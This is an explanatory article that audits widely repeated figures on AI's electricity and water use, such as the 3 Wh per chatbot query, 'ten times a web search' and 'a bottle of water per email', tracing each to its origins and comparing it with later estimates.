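# How accurate are the popular figures about AI, and do the wrong ones affect policy?

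## What has to be checked before a figure about AI can be trusted?

Popular figures about artificial intelligence (AI) are the numbers that journalists, officials, companies and campaigners repeat about what AI systems consume, what they cost and what they can do. The best known concern resources, such as the claims that a chatbot reply uses a bottle of water, that it uses ten times the electricity of a web search, and that training one model emits as much carbon as five cars over their lifetimes. Others concern money, such as the claim that a leading model was trained for under $6 million, or ability, such as a model's percentile in a professional exam.

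Many figures about AI's resource use began as outsiders' estimates, because developers disclose little. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 20 most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives software access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the text those models handled went through models with no published environmental data, direct or indirect. People then quote outsiders' estimates without the conditions their makers attached.

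### What the figures count

Most of the figures describe large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers build such a model through training, a one-off computation in which a program processes vast amounts of text until it becomes good at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Inference is the computation the finished model performs each time someone uses it.

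A figure for one chatbot reply depends on whether it includes a share of the computation used to train the model. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI, puts the training of a recent leading model at around 10^26 arithmetic operations, or FLOP, and a single response at around 10^14, so one training run takes as much computation as about a trillion responses. "Training" can mean only the final run, which produced the released model, or it can also include experiments and abandoned models, on which companies use several times as much computing as on the final run.

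The second distinction, which matters for energy figures, is between power and energy. Power is the rate at which energy is used, measured in watts, while energy is an amount, measured in watt-hours (Wh) or kilowatt-hours (1 kWh is 1,000 Wh). A 2-kilowatt kettle that runs for three minutes, a twentieth of an hour, uses 100 Wh. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot's answer to a 100-word message takes about 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy used to develop the model, so the kettle uses about as much energy as 170 answers.

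Power and energy are easy to confuse. Science Feedback's fact-check *Training and using ChatGPT uses a lot of energy* defines the watt-hour, a unit of energy, as a kind of power. The mistake is harmless there, but it can matter for power stations and data centres. *Sorry, Wrong Number* (Koomey, Calwell and colleagues, 2002), a study of misused energy statistics, examined the rule of thumb that one megawatt (a million watts) supplies 1,000 homes. In California, a megawatt covered the average use of about 1,200 homes, but only about 600 at the hour of highest demand. For wind farms, whose output varies, grid operators counted 350 homes per megawatt.

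A figure for AI's water use may measure either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water that a data centre or power station takes from a source, and consumption is the part it does not return, mostly because it evaporates. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google's data centres consume 80% of the water they withdraw. The journalist Karen Hao wrote in her book *Empire of AI* that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. She later corrected "consume" to "use" because the estimate was of withdrawal (Hao, 2025).

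It also has to be checked whether an "average" is a median, the middle value in an ordered list, or a mean, the total divided by the count. Suppose nine people each ask a chatbot a question that uses 0.3 Wh, and a tenth gives an AI agent, a system that works through many steps on its own, a job that uses 150 Wh. The median prompt uses 0.3 Wh and the mean is about 15 Wh. The median describes an ordinary question better, but only the mean gives the right total when multiplied by the number of prompts.

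Elsworth and colleagues at Google report a median of 0.24 Wh for a text prompt to the company's Gemini assistant. They chose the median because a few heavy prompts distort the mean. Unusually, they calculated it by averaging the energy per prompt for each model behind the assistant, ranking the models by that average, and taking the average for the model that served the middle prompt. The result therefore doesn't reflect differences between light and heavy prompts to the same model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave 0.34 Wh for "the average query" in a June 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes. Altman did not explain what the number covers, so nobody can tell whether ChatGPT's queries take more energy than Gemini's.

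A maximum can also be mistaken for an average. The 169 litres of water a second in Google's plans for a data centre in Chile is the most the company could draw under its permit. Hao writes "could use" for this reason, and shortening it to "uses" would present the limit as measured consumption.

### The audit

An audit of a popular figure works through five questions:

1. What exactly do people say, in what unit and about what?
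2. Who said it first? The first source is the earliest document or remark that contains the figure or the estimate behind it. It may be older than the article everyone cites.
3. What did that source measure, if it measured anything?
4. What changed as others repeated the figure?
5. What is the best current estimate of the thing that the figure claims to describe?

The procedure extends one that Koomey and colleagues applied to energy statistics. They first fixed definitions and boundaries, then assessed the data, then tested the inferences people had drawn. Testing an inference often needs no new data. Around 2000, for example, investors were repeating a forecast that computers and the Internet would take half of all US electricity within about a decade. Koomey and colleagues compared it with the official forecast for total demand. For both forecasts to be right, all other uses of electricity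 would have had to shrink by about a third by 2010, while the number of households grew by 12%.

Some audits stop at the third question. Luccioni and colleagues traced the claim that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 10% to a 2021 report from Boston Consulting Group, a consultancy. The report gave a range of 5 to 10%, for which the firm cited its experience with clients but gave no detailed calculation. The figure makes the industry look good, and there is no underlying measurement to compare with other evidence.

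Where numbers do exist, two ratios summarise the result:

- Drift ratio = the figure as people repeat it ÷ the figure its first source gave for the same thing
- Error ratio = the figure as people repeat it ÷ the best current estimate of what it claims to describe

An error ratio of 1 means a match, a ratio above 1 means an overstatement, and a ratio below 1 means an understatement. A ratio of one tenth is as bad as a ratio of ten.

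Both checks are necessary because a figure can be quoted accurately and still be wrong. In 1999 the analyst Mark Mills estimated that the Internet used 8% of US electricity, and an article he wrote with Peter Huber for *Forbes* made the number famous. Others repeated the 8% unchanged, so the drift ratio was 1 and a check of the quotation alone would have found no error. But the estimate was at least eight times too high. Mills had assumed that a personal computer with its accessories drew 1,000 watts, while Koomey and colleagues think 200 is more reasonable. He had also assumed that every router drew 1,000 watts, when most drew 40 or less.

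The opposite happened to an estimate by the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather. In Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026), he estimated the electricity used by 1,138 prompts he had typed over eight weeks into Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. His estimate was about 170 kWh in total, or about 150 Wh a prompt, with a range of 60 to 290 Wh. Fast Company Middle East's *How much energy does agentic AI actually use?* gave the figure per prompt as 150 kilowatt-hours, about what an average American household uses in five days. The drift ratio is 1,000. The error ratio is also about 1,000, or roughly 500 to 2,500 across the range of the estimate. A reader could have caught the mistake from the article itself, which put a prompt at 600 times the electricity of a chatbot query and gave 0.24 Wh for the query. Multiplying the two gives 144 Wh.

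An error ratio is only as reliable as the estimate used to calculate it. *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling* (2026), a Microsoft study, estimates that the median query to a large, efficiently run model takes 0.31 Wh, but the middle half of its results runs from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh. An error ratio based on such an estimate should be given as a range. A figure 1.5 times the median may not be wrong, because it is still within the middle half of the results.

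### What changes in repetition

Five things change most often as a figure spreads.

- The unit: watt-hours became kilowatt-hours in Hausfather's case, and a Chilean government document that labelled cubic metres as litres put a comparison in *Empire of AI* out by a factor of 1,000.
- The boundary, meaning what a figure counts and leaves out: Google's "five drops" of water per prompt cover cooling at its data centres, and Mukherjee (2026), in *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops*, reports that the figure is far higher with the water that power plants use.
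- The date: the claim that a chatbot query takes ten times the electricity of a web search rests partly on a figure for searches that Google published in 2009.
- The statistic: Fast Company Middle East called Hausfather's 150 a median, when it is a total divided by a count and so a mean.
- The subject: the "five cars" estimate described one unusually large automated search for a better model design, and people now quote it for AI training in general.

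A change in what a figure counts is the hardest of these to spot, because the number can stay the same. Elsworth and colleagues measured the energy used by one Gemini prompt in two ways. They got 0.10 Wh when they counted only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres. They got 0.24 Wh when they took the whole fleet and added the ordinary processors and memory, the idle machines Google keeps ready, and the cooling and other overheads. Even the larger figure leaves out training, the networks outside the data centre and the user's device.

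The carbon figure of 0.03 grams per prompt includes a credit for the clean electricity that Google buys, which lowers the emissions counted per kilowatt-hour from 345 grams to 94. Without that credit, the figure is about 0.09 grams. Both figures follow accepted accounting rules, but Luccioni and colleagues want regulators to require the one without the credit.

### When there is no ratio, and when an old figure was fair

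The ratio of two figures is meaningful only if both cover the same things. A LinkedIn post of February 2025 claimed that using GPT-4, then one of OpenAI's main models, ten times a day for a year emits as much carbon dioxide as a flight from New York to Paris. Science Feedback reproduced the chatbot estimate at about 992 kilograms, while the most transparent flight calculator gave 322 kilograms per passenger. The threefold difference doesn't measure the post's error, because the chatbot estimate covered the whole life of the equipment, from mining the raw materials to disposal, and the flight estimate covered only the fuel burnt on the way. The chatbot estimate also assumed a "small conversation" each time, and assuming a tweet-length task instead reduced the year's total to 124 kilograms.

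Drift ratios run into the same difficulty. In 1989 the engineer Jane Clemmensen roughly estimated that poor power quality, such as voltage dips but not outages, cost American manufacturers $12.8 to $25.6 billion a year. Koomey and colleagues, who include Clemmensen (by then Jane Thornton), recount that a 1998 review cited $25 billion as the cost of all reliability problems to the whole economy. The number had barely changed, but a drift ratio of 1 would be absurd because Clemmensen never estimated the cost that the review described. The audit therefore has to record a change of boundary and leave the ratio blank.

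A figure's error ratio can also grow as the figure ages. Elsworth and colleagues report that the energy of the median Gemini prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025, which implies about 8 Wh at the start. A figure of 8 Wh would therefore have been correct in May 2024 but had an error ratio of 33 a year later. In 2022 researchers measured about 4 Wh a prompt for BLOOM, an openly available language model, but it was handling one request at a time, and commercial services save energy by processing many together. Age also explains part of the error in the 3 Wh per ChatGPT query that circulated from 2023. Epoch AI's *How much energy does ChatGPT use?* (2025) arrived at 0.3 Wh with a similar method, and attributes some of the gap to more efficient models. It is fair to judge a figure's author by what people could have known at the time, and anyone who still repeats it by today's estimate.

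A figure can also become too low over time. Google's median of 0.24 Wh per prompt, from May 2025, describes a short exchange with a chatbot. In the summer of 2026, each of Hausfather's prompts triggered on average about 12 calls to the model and the processing of 2.9 million tokens, compared with around a thousand tokens for a simple chat. Applying Google's median to those prompts would put eight weeks of work at about 0.3 kWh instead of 170 kWh, which is too low by a factor of roughly 600.

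## Does a chatbot query use ten times the electricity of a web search?

The claim is made either as an amount, about 3 Wh per ChatGPT query, or as a comparison, ten times the electricity of a Google search. News reports often give both, and more than half of the 100 articles that Luccioni and colleagues examined in April 2025 gave at least one. The two need to be checked separately because newer estimates exist for the chatbot query, but the comparison also depends on a figure for web searches that dates from 2009.

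### Where the 3 Wh came from

The web search figure in this comparison comes from a January 2009 post in which Google disputed a much higher estimate of its own product's emissions. Alex Wissner-Gross of Harvard had calculated that a typical search emits 7 grams of carbon dioxide, and people were comparing a search to half the energy of boiling a kettle. Google (2009) replied that the average search uses 0.0003 kWh, or 0.3 Wh, and emits 0.2 grams. This includes the servers that handle the query and the work done beforehand, such as building the index of the web. It excludes the user's computer, which according to Google uses more energy during a search than Google itself does. The post doesn't show how Google calculated the figure.

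The other half began in February 2023, when John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, told Reuters that an exchange with a large language model "likely cost 10 times more than a standard keyword search". The Reuters article, republished in Inquirer Business as *For tech giants, AI like Bing and Bard poses billion-dollar search problem* (2023), is about money. In it, analysts warn that Google's expenses could rise by $6 billion if a chatbot handled half of its queries. The main reason is the price of the chips, which companies spread over several years, and electricity adds to the cost.

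A tenfold difference in cost is weak evidence of a tenfold difference in electricity use, because electricity is a small part of the cost. In the same article, the bank Morgan Stanley estimates that a Google search costs about a fifth of a cent, so Hennessy's exchange would cost about two cents. At an assumed price of 10 cents per kWh, 3 Wh of electricity costs 0.03 cents, or 1.5% of the two cents. A chatbot exchange could have cost ten times as much as a search while using either three or thirty times as much electricity.

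The remark about money became a figure for energy in October 2023, in a commentary in *Joule* by de Vries (2023), *The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence*. De Vries is a doctoral candidate in Amsterdam who also runs a research company on the side effects of digital technology. According to the summary in IT World Canada, he quoted Hennessy's remark and took it to suggest about 3 Wh per interaction, ten times the 0.3 Wh for a Google search. Luccioni and colleagues point out that Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, or with Microsoft, which supplied its computing. His remark was therefore second-hand evidence even about ChatGPT's cost.

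The commentary's second calculation starts from an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that ChatGPT needed 3,617 servers holding 28,936 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. De Vries calculated that these would use 564 megawatt-hours (MWh) a day. That comes to 2.9 Wh a query if ChatGPT was answering about 195 million queries a day. Epoch AI traces the 3 Wh figure to this calculation, but Luccioni and colleagues trace it to Hennessy.

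Both estimates were weak, so their near agreement provides little confirmation. One multiplied a 14-year-old figure by a ratio of costs. Epoch AI found that the other assumed that a typical query has 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 tokens of output (about 1,500 words), and that the servers always draw their maximum power.

Two respected institutions adopted the figure in 2024. In January the International Energy Agency put a ChatGPT request at 2.9 Wh, ten times a Google search, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI may eventually consume a quarter of America's power by 2030*. In May the Electric Power Research Institute, which does research for the electricity industry, wrote in *Powering Intelligence* that early AI applications need "about ten times the electricity", comparing 2.9 Wh for a ChatGPT query with 0.3 Wh for a search.

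The 3 Wh figure has a drift ratio of about 1, because people repeat what de Vries wrote. The "ten times" claim has no drift ratio, because Hennessy was talking about cost and gave no electricity figure to compare later versions with.

### Four later estimates

Four estimates from 2025 put an ordinary text query at about a tenth of the old figure.

| Source | Wh per query | How they got it | What it covers | 3 Wh ÷ estimate |
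|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 0.3 | Calculation from public information | Typical ChatGPT answer, with server and data-centre overheads | 10 |
| Altman, OpenAI | 0.34 | Not stated | "Average query", not defined | 9 |
| Elsworth and colleagues, Google | 0.24 | Measurement | Median Gemini text prompt, with idle machines and overheads | 12.5 |
| Microsoft researchers | 0.31 | Simulation | Median query to a large open model, with overheads but without idle machines | 10 |

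Epoch AI's calculation is the easiest to check. Epoch AI assumes that GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time, uses 100 billion of its parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token.

1. Each token takes two operations per active parameter. An answer of 500 tokens therefore takes 500 × 2 × 100 billion = 10^14 FLOP.
2. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform almost 10^15 FLOP a second, so at full speed the answer would take 0.1 seconds of one chip's time. In practice chips that serve chatbots reach perhaps 10% of full speed, which makes it about one second.
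3. With its share of the server and the data centre, a chip can draw up to 1,500 watts, and on average it draws about 70% of that, or 1,050 watts.
4. 1,050 watts for one second is 1,050 watt-seconds. Dividing by 3,600 gives 0.29 Wh.

Much of the difference from the older estimate comes from the assumed length of the answer. SemiAnalysis had assumed four times as many output tokens and a model with 1.75 times as many active parameters. By Epoch AI's method, those two assumptions make a query use seven times as much energy, even on the same hardware. Epoch AI's assumption of 500 tokens is itself high, since responses in a large collection of chatbot conversations averaged about 260. But Epoch AI had to guess the size of GPT-4o and how busy OpenAI's chips are. Other plausible guesses give 0.1 to 4 Wh, a range that includes the old figure.

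Google had measurements for quantities that Epoch AI had to assume. Of Google's 0.24 Wh per prompt, the AI chips use 0.14 Wh and the ordinary processors and memory beside them use 0.06 Wh. Idle machines and data-centre overheads add about 0.02 Wh each. Energy per prompt fell 33-fold between May 2024 and May 2025. Elsworth and colleagues attribute a factor of 23 to changes in the models and a further factor of 1.4 to machines spending less time idle.

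The Microsoft study, *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, simulated three openly available models with between 253 and 671 billion parameters. For each model the researchers drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, server power and data-centre overhead, and calculated

energy = server power × output tokens ÷ tokens produced per second × data-centre overhead.

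The simulation took its speeds from Nvidia's benchmarks of fully loaded servers, and the median answer had 300 tokens. Where outsiders had measured the same models under realistic conditions, their results mostly fell within the simulated range. For Llama 3.1 405B, for example, the simulated median was 0.39 Wh, and two outside measurements were both 0.21 Wh.

Altman's unexplained figure agrees with the other three, which is some reason to believe it.

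### How wrong are the two claims?

For a short text query in 2025, the 3 Wh figure is about 10 times the estimated electricity use, with a range of 9 to 12.5 times across the four estimates. The middle half of the results in the Microsoft simulation runs from 0.16 to 0.60 Wh, which widens the range to between 5 and 19 times. Epoch AI's 2026 guide gives 0.6 Wh, including a share of the energy for developing the model, and the 3 Wh figure is 5 times that.

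It is harder to say whether 3 Wh was already wrong in 2023. The median Gemini prompt still used about 8 Wh in May 2024, the month in which EPRI published 2.9 Wh for ChatGPT. If ChatGPT used a similar amount then, the 3 Wh figure was too low. The 8 Wh figure needs caution, because Google's median depends on a single model and can shift sharply overnight when that model changes. Still, Google's data do not support the common view that 3 Wh was always a wild exaggeration. The figure was poorly derived but may have been reasonable for a year or so.

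The comparison with a search is less reliable, because no good estimate exists for the search. Dividing the four newer figures by Google's 0.3 Wh gives ratios of 0.8 to 1.1, so a chatbot query in 2025 used about as much electricity as a Google search in 2009, before 16 years of progress in hardware. The Microsoft researchers know of no newer public figure and think that 0.3 Wh probably overstates what a search uses today. If a search now uses a tenth of that, a chatbot query does use about ten times as much, but the popular figure is right only by coincidence.

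Searches have changed in the other direction. Google now runs language models as part of search and often places a generated paragraph above the results, whether or not the user wants one. Joshi complains about this in *Big tech's selective disclosure masks AI's real climate impact*. The "standard keyword search" Hennessy had in mind is becoming rare. The error ratio of the "ten times" claim is unknown.

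### What happens when people multiply the low figures

The newer figures describe one ordinary query. People also multiply them by a number of queries to estimate total electricity use, and that estimate can be far too low.

In November 2026 Elizabeth Dunn and Jiaying Zhao wrote in the *Washington Post* that asking a chatbot 100 questions uses roughly as much electricity as heating a burrito, an estimate based on the median query. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, reply that an estimate for 100 questions should use the mean. In their model the median request takes 0.297 Wh and the mean is 0.797 Wh. A hundred requests drawn from the whole range would be expected to use about 80 Wh, nearly three times the roughly 30 Wh used by a hundred median requests.

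Garland and Heneghan, of Griffith University in Australia, built their model in two parts. The first estimates the energy of a single request from the number of input and output tokens. It covers six kinds of task, from general chat to deep problem solving, and four hypothetical AI model designs based on recent open models. They set the hardware speed using 6 of Nvidia's published benchmark results, then tested the model on 13 others. Its predictions were within a factor of two for 12 of them.

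In this model, a general chat request uses 0.26 Wh on average, a reasoning request 1.6 Wh, and a deep problem-solving request 5.5 Wh. As a result, the heaviest 10% of requests use 58% of the electricity, and the heaviest 1% use 23%.

The second part applies these results to a university with 20,000 students. It counts the people who use AI each week, the messages they send, and the further model calls those messages trigger when an agent is at work. The simple method multiplies the median by the number of prompts users type. The results below are averages over many simulated universities.

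| Scenario | Prompts typed a year | Calls to a model | Prompts × median | Modelled total | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, use as observed | 17.2 million | 19.4 million | 5.1 MWh | 17.3 MWh | 3.4 times |
| 2026, university promotes AI | 32.1 million | 44.2 million | 9.5 MWh | 53.9 MWh | 5.7 times |
| 2030, AI built into most work | 64.6 million | 140.2 million | 19.2 MWh | 287.4 MWh | 15 times |

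The 3.4 is the product of three factors. Each prompt typed leads to 1.13 calls on average, mean electricity use is 2.7 times the median, and the extra calls use about 1.1 times as much electricity as the ordinary mix. By 2030, the first factor is projected to grow to 2.2 and the third to 2.6. Agents would then use 78% of the electricity, much of it to process documents and search results passed between steps.

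These results are all modelled, and nobody has metered a university's AI use to test them. The number of messages has some support, since the model's most likely value for 2026 is 30 per user a week and Virginia Tech reported 34. The mix of tasks and the number of agent calls are mostly assumptions. Garland and Heneghan assume that general chat makes up only 20 to 40% of requests and the two kinds of reasoning 14 to 35%. The gap would be smaller at a university where people mostly ask short questions. These uncertainties give the 2026 estimate a wide range, from 3.1 to 47.1 MWh.

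The 2030 scenario also assumes that efficiency stays at today's level. Hardware and software would have to become about 17 times as efficient to bring its total back to 17.3 MWh. The Microsoft researchers think that improvements they can already foresee could raise efficiency by a factor of 8 to 20. Such gains would affect the ratio of 15 less than the total, because a gain that reduces the energy used by every request also lowers the median.

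The amounts of electricity are small even where the ratios are large. An average American household uses about 10.5 MWh a year. The modelled university of 20,000 students currently uses less electricity for AI than two such households use in total, and in the 2030 scenario it would use the same amount as 27 households.

### From one query to 2.5 billion

The same multiplication matters more for a whole service. In July 2025 ChatGPT was handling about 2.5 billion prompts a day. At Altman's figure of 0.34 Wh each, they would use 0.85 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a day, about as much as 30,000 American households. The table shows how this total would rise if a minority of prompts used more energy and the rest still used 0.34 Wh.

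| Assumption about the 2.5 billion prompts | GWh a day |
|---|---|
| All take 0.34 Wh | 0.85 |
| 10% are long reasoning queries at 3.91 Wh | 1.7 |
| 1% come with a 200-page document, at 40 Wh | 1.8 |
| 1% are jobs for a coding agent, at 150 Wh | 4.6 |
| All take 3 Wh, the old figure | 7.5 |

The 3.91 Wh is the Microsoft study's median for queries with about 5,000 tokens of output. The 40 Wh is Epoch AI's estimate for an input of 100,000 tokens. That energy is used once per upload, and better software could reduce it. The 150 Wh is Hausfather's estimate for his own prompts to Claude Code. The percentages are only illustrative, except for the 10%, which the Microsoft researchers chose to match data on how many tokens such queries account for.

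Even these sums are too low in one respect, because they use a median for the reasoning queries. The Microsoft researchers avoided this by adding up individual simulated queries, and they included spare capacity and networking. They estimated that a billion short queries took 0.73 GWh, compared with 0.31 GWh when calculated from the median. With 10% long queries, the total was 1.7 GWh. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, the daily totals would be 1.8 and 4.3 GWh.

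These objections may not apply to Altman's figure. If his "average" is a mean over all ChatGPT use, it already includes queries with long documents and reasoning, and 0.85 GWh was the right total at the time. If it is a median, or covers only plain chat, the true total could be several times higher. OpenAI could settle the question by saying how it calculated the average.

### The case against company figures

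Joshi, who writes from within the climate movement, calls Google's paper by far the most detailed disclosure of its kind but still thinks it misleads. His strongest objection is to Google's use of the median, which doesn't reflect how much electricity heavy prompts use. Google evidently has the data to publish the mean as well, but it published only the median.

Elsworth and colleagues calculated their median in a way that slightly weakens the objection. The 0.24 Wh is an average over all prompts to one model, so it already includes that model's heavy prompts. The gap between Google's median and its mean, which only Google can disclose, may therefore be smaller than the factor of 2.7 in Garland and Heneghan's model, and multiplying 0.24 Wh by 3.4 would not give a reliable total.

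Joshi also objects that the figure covers only text, while Google promotes video generators, which use far more energy. This is a fair criticism of anyone who quotes 0.24 Wh as the energy use of "AI", but less fair to the paper, which uses the term "text prompt" throughout.

His broadest objection is that per-query figures divert attention from totals. Google's electricity use is rising faster than before, and he asks how that fits with a product that supposedly uses next to nothing. Both can be true, because a small amount per query multiplied by a fast-growing number of queries gives a growing total, and the company's total also includes training and all its other services. The Microsoft researchers themselves warn that more efficient queries can lead to more and longer ones. A per-query figure helps someone decide whether to ask a chatbot a question, but someone planning a power station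 needs the total.

Google and Microsoft sell AI services, so they benefit from low figures. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025), in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the German Informatics Society, argue that independent verification should replace self-reporting. The best reason to trust the companies' figures is that outsiders reach similar results for short queries. Epoch AI published its 0.3 Wh estimate before either Altman or Google released a number. Garland and Heneghan did not adjust their model to fit the companies' figures, but their agreement is weaker evidence because they took several assumptions from the Microsoft study, including the average power of the servers and the allowance for spare capacity. The measurements of open models are more independent, but they are not direct evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini.

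None of the four estimates includes the energy used to develop the model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that developing Olmo 3, a family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, used about 12.3 GWh. Experiments and failed runs took 82% of the computing time on the main cluster. How much development adds to each query depends almost entirely on how many queries the model answers. Spread across a billion queries, 12.3 GWh adds 12.3 Wh to each, about 40 times the energy used to answer it, but across a trillion it adds only about 0.01 Wh.

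## Does a chatbot use a bottle of water for every reply?

The claim that ChatGPT uses a bottle of water for every reply, or for every short email, rests on researchers' estimate of the electricity a reply takes, multiplied by the water needed for each kilowatt-hour. Any error in the electricity figure carries over to the water figure. The result also depends heavily on which water they count.

### From thirty replies a bottle to one

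The bottle comparison dates from April 2023 and comes from *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a study from the University of California, Riverside, and the University of Texas at Arlington. The researchers said at the time that ChatGPT needs 500 ml of water for a conversation of 20 to 50 questions and answers, as reported in The Markup's *The Secret Water Footprint of AI Technology* (2023). The current version of the paper estimates that 500 ml is enough for 10 to 50 medium-length responses from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020.

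The formula is:

water = server energy × (on-site water per kWh + overhead × off-site water per kWh)

On-site water evaporates to cool the data centre. Off-site water evaporates at the power stations that supply its electricity, and the off-site figure includes evaporation from the reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. The overhead is the data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. It applies only to the off-site term, because power stations also have to supply the pumps, fans and chillers.

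Li and colleagues estimated that a chatbot reply of 150 to 300 words uses 16.9 ml of water in the United States, so a bottle covers about 30 replies. Only 2.2 ml of that is used at the data centre. They assumed that a reply takes 4 Wh of electricity and calculated that each kWh uses 4.23 litres of water (0.55 litres on-site, plus 3.142 litres off-site multiplied by an overhead of 1.17). The result varies with location, from 7 ml per reply in Ireland to 47.5 ml in Washington State.

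In September 2024 the *Washington Post* published a much higher figure in Verma and Tan's article *A Bottle of Water Per Email*. Shaolei Ren, one of the Riverside researchers, calculated for the article that GPT-4, a later and larger model, needs 519 ml of water and 140 Wh of electricity to write a 100-word email. The article refers readers to the 2023 paper for its method, but the 519 ml figure is 31 times the paper's estimate for a longer text. The formula was the same, and nearly all of the increase came from raising the electricity figure from 4 Wh to 140 Wh.

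The 140 Wh figure is implausible. Each server that ran GPT-4 drew about 10 kilowatts, so it would take about 50 seconds to use 140 Wh. Andy Masley points out in *I might have found the specific way* that one short email would have had to occupy an entire server for that long, but such servers answer many prompts at once and take a few seconds over each.

A second check is to compare the cost of the electricity with OpenAI's prices. An OpenAI employee who blogs as hauntsaninja (2025) calculated in *WaPo is very wrong on ChatGPT energy use* that 0.14 kWh costs a data centre about 0.84 cents. OpenAI was then charging 0.06 to 0.12 cents for that much text from GPT-4o, so it would have spent at least $7 on electricity for every dollar of revenue. GPT-4o was cheaper than the model the *Post* described, but prices for models of GPT-4's quality had fallen only sixfold since 2023. Even at six times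 0.12 cents, the customer would have paid less than the electricity cost.

### Where the 140 watt-hours came from

Masley, an independent researcher and a persistent critic of claims about AI's water use, tried to reconstruct the figure before Ren had explained it. He started from a podcast in which Ren said that writing two emails with GPT-4 uses as much energy as driving a Tesla Model 3 for a mile. That is about 273 Wh, or 137 Wh per email. Ren also said that he had scaled up his estimate from small open models to GPT-4's rumoured 1.8 trillion parameters.

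A later paper from Ren's group put a 500-word text from Llama-3-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, at 17 Wh. For 150 words that is 5.1 Wh. GPT-4 was supposedly 26 times as large, and 26 × 5.1 Wh is 133 Wh. If this was the route, Masley sees four errors in it:

- GPT-4 reportedly used only about 280 billion of its parameters for each token, so scaling by the total made the result about 6 times too high.
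- The Llama figure assumed that energy rises in proportion to the length of the text, while measurements of a similar model showed a smaller rise. This adds a factor of 1.5.
- The Llama measurements came from a research set-up that may use 4 to 20 times as much energy as a commercial service.
- Ren's estimate was for 100 to 200 words, and the *Post* may have applied it to 100. This adds another 1.5.

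Multiplying the factors gives 54 to 270, which would put the email's energy use at 0.5 to 2.6 Wh. Masley concedes that the errors are not fully independent. Ren's podcast remarks are on record, but Masley inferred both the 26-fold step from Llama to GPT-4 and the confusion over the number of words. GPT-4's design is known only from a leak.

Ren has since given a different explanation. In an email quoted in Sentient's *Everyone's Talking About ChatGPT's Water Use*, he says the energy figure came from the mid-2024 version of EcoLogits, a free online calculator run by a French non-profit. EcoLogits is based on measurements of open models, in which energy per token rises in proportion to the number of parameters. It uses leaks and estimates to extend this result to closed models (Lucks 2025, *Ecologits Estimates Resource Consumption of Language Models*).

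The numbers support Ren's account. *A Water Efficiency Dataset for African Data Centers* (Shumba, Tshekiso and colleagues, 2024), which Ren co-wrote, uses the EcoLogits calculator's figure of 232 Wh for 250 tokens of GPT-4 output. At that rate, a 100-word email of about 133 tokens takes 123 Wh. Multiplying this by 4.23 litres per kWh gives 522 ml of water, and multiplying it by the 1.17 overhead gives 144 Wh of electricity. Both results are within 3% of what the *Post* printed. The newspaper's figure for Texas, which Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT energy emergency* gives as 235 ml, also implies 124 Wh by the 2023 paper's formula. The match isn't proof, because Shumba and colleagues used the calculator in November 2024, two months after the *Post* article.

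Masley was therefore probably wrong about how the estimate was reached, but right that the main problem was extrapolating from small models to a very large one. EcoLogits estimated that GPT-4 used 89 times as much energy as Llama-3-70B for the same text, though GPT-4 supposedly had 25 times as many parameters in total and only 4 times as many in use for each token. EcoLogits also assumed that a server handles one request at a time. Shumba and colleagues warned that such extrapolated estimates may be less accurate for large closed models, but the *Post*'s method note did not include this warning.

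### What a reply uses now

Ren told Sentient that the figure was the best estimate possible at the time, but "should not be used to describe general AI/ChatGPT or today's optimized systems". His new estimate, reported by someone who corresponded with him in May 2026, is about 15 ml for an average chatbot reply, roughly 5 ml of it at the data centre. It comes without a calculation. EcoLogits itself now gives 6.11 ml for an email.

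Energy estimates from 2025 suggest that a reply uses less water. If a reply uses 0.3 Wh, as Epoch AI estimates, then at the 2023 paper's rate of 4.23 litres per kWh it uses about 1.3 ml of water. At the same rate, a reply would have to use about 3.5 Wh to reach Ren's 15 ml. That is too high for a short text reply but possible for an average that includes long documents and reasoning.

Company figures are lower still because they include less water. Google's "five drops" per prompt are 0.26 ml of cooling water. Adding the water used off-site to generate the prompt's 0.24 Wh of electricity, at the US average rate, would bring the total to about 1 ml, four times the published number.

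Altman's water figure, from the same June 2025 post as his 0.34 Wh, is 0.000085 gallons, or 0.32 ml. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman's Lies About ChatGPT Are Growing Bolder* notes that he gave no evidence for either number. He didn't say which water he had counted, but his two figures indicate that he included only on-site cooling. They work out to 0.95 litres per kWh, close to the 1 litre that Google reports for such cooling. Generating 0.34 Wh at an average American power station would consume another 1.07 ml, about three times his figure.

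| Estimate | Energy | Water | Water counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, GPT-3 reply | 4 Wh | 16.9 ml | On-site and off-site |
| *Washington Post*, 100-word GPT-4 email | 140 Wh | 519 ml | On-site and off-site |
| Ren, average chatbot reply, 2026 | Not given | about 15 ml | On-site and off-site |
| EcoLogits, ChatGPT email, as quoted by Sentient | Not given | 6.1 ml | Not given |
| Epoch AI's energy at the 2023 paper's water rate | 0.3 Wh | 1.3 ml | On-site and off-site |
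| Altman, "average query", 2025 | 0.34 Wh | 0.32 ml | Not stated, apparently on-site |
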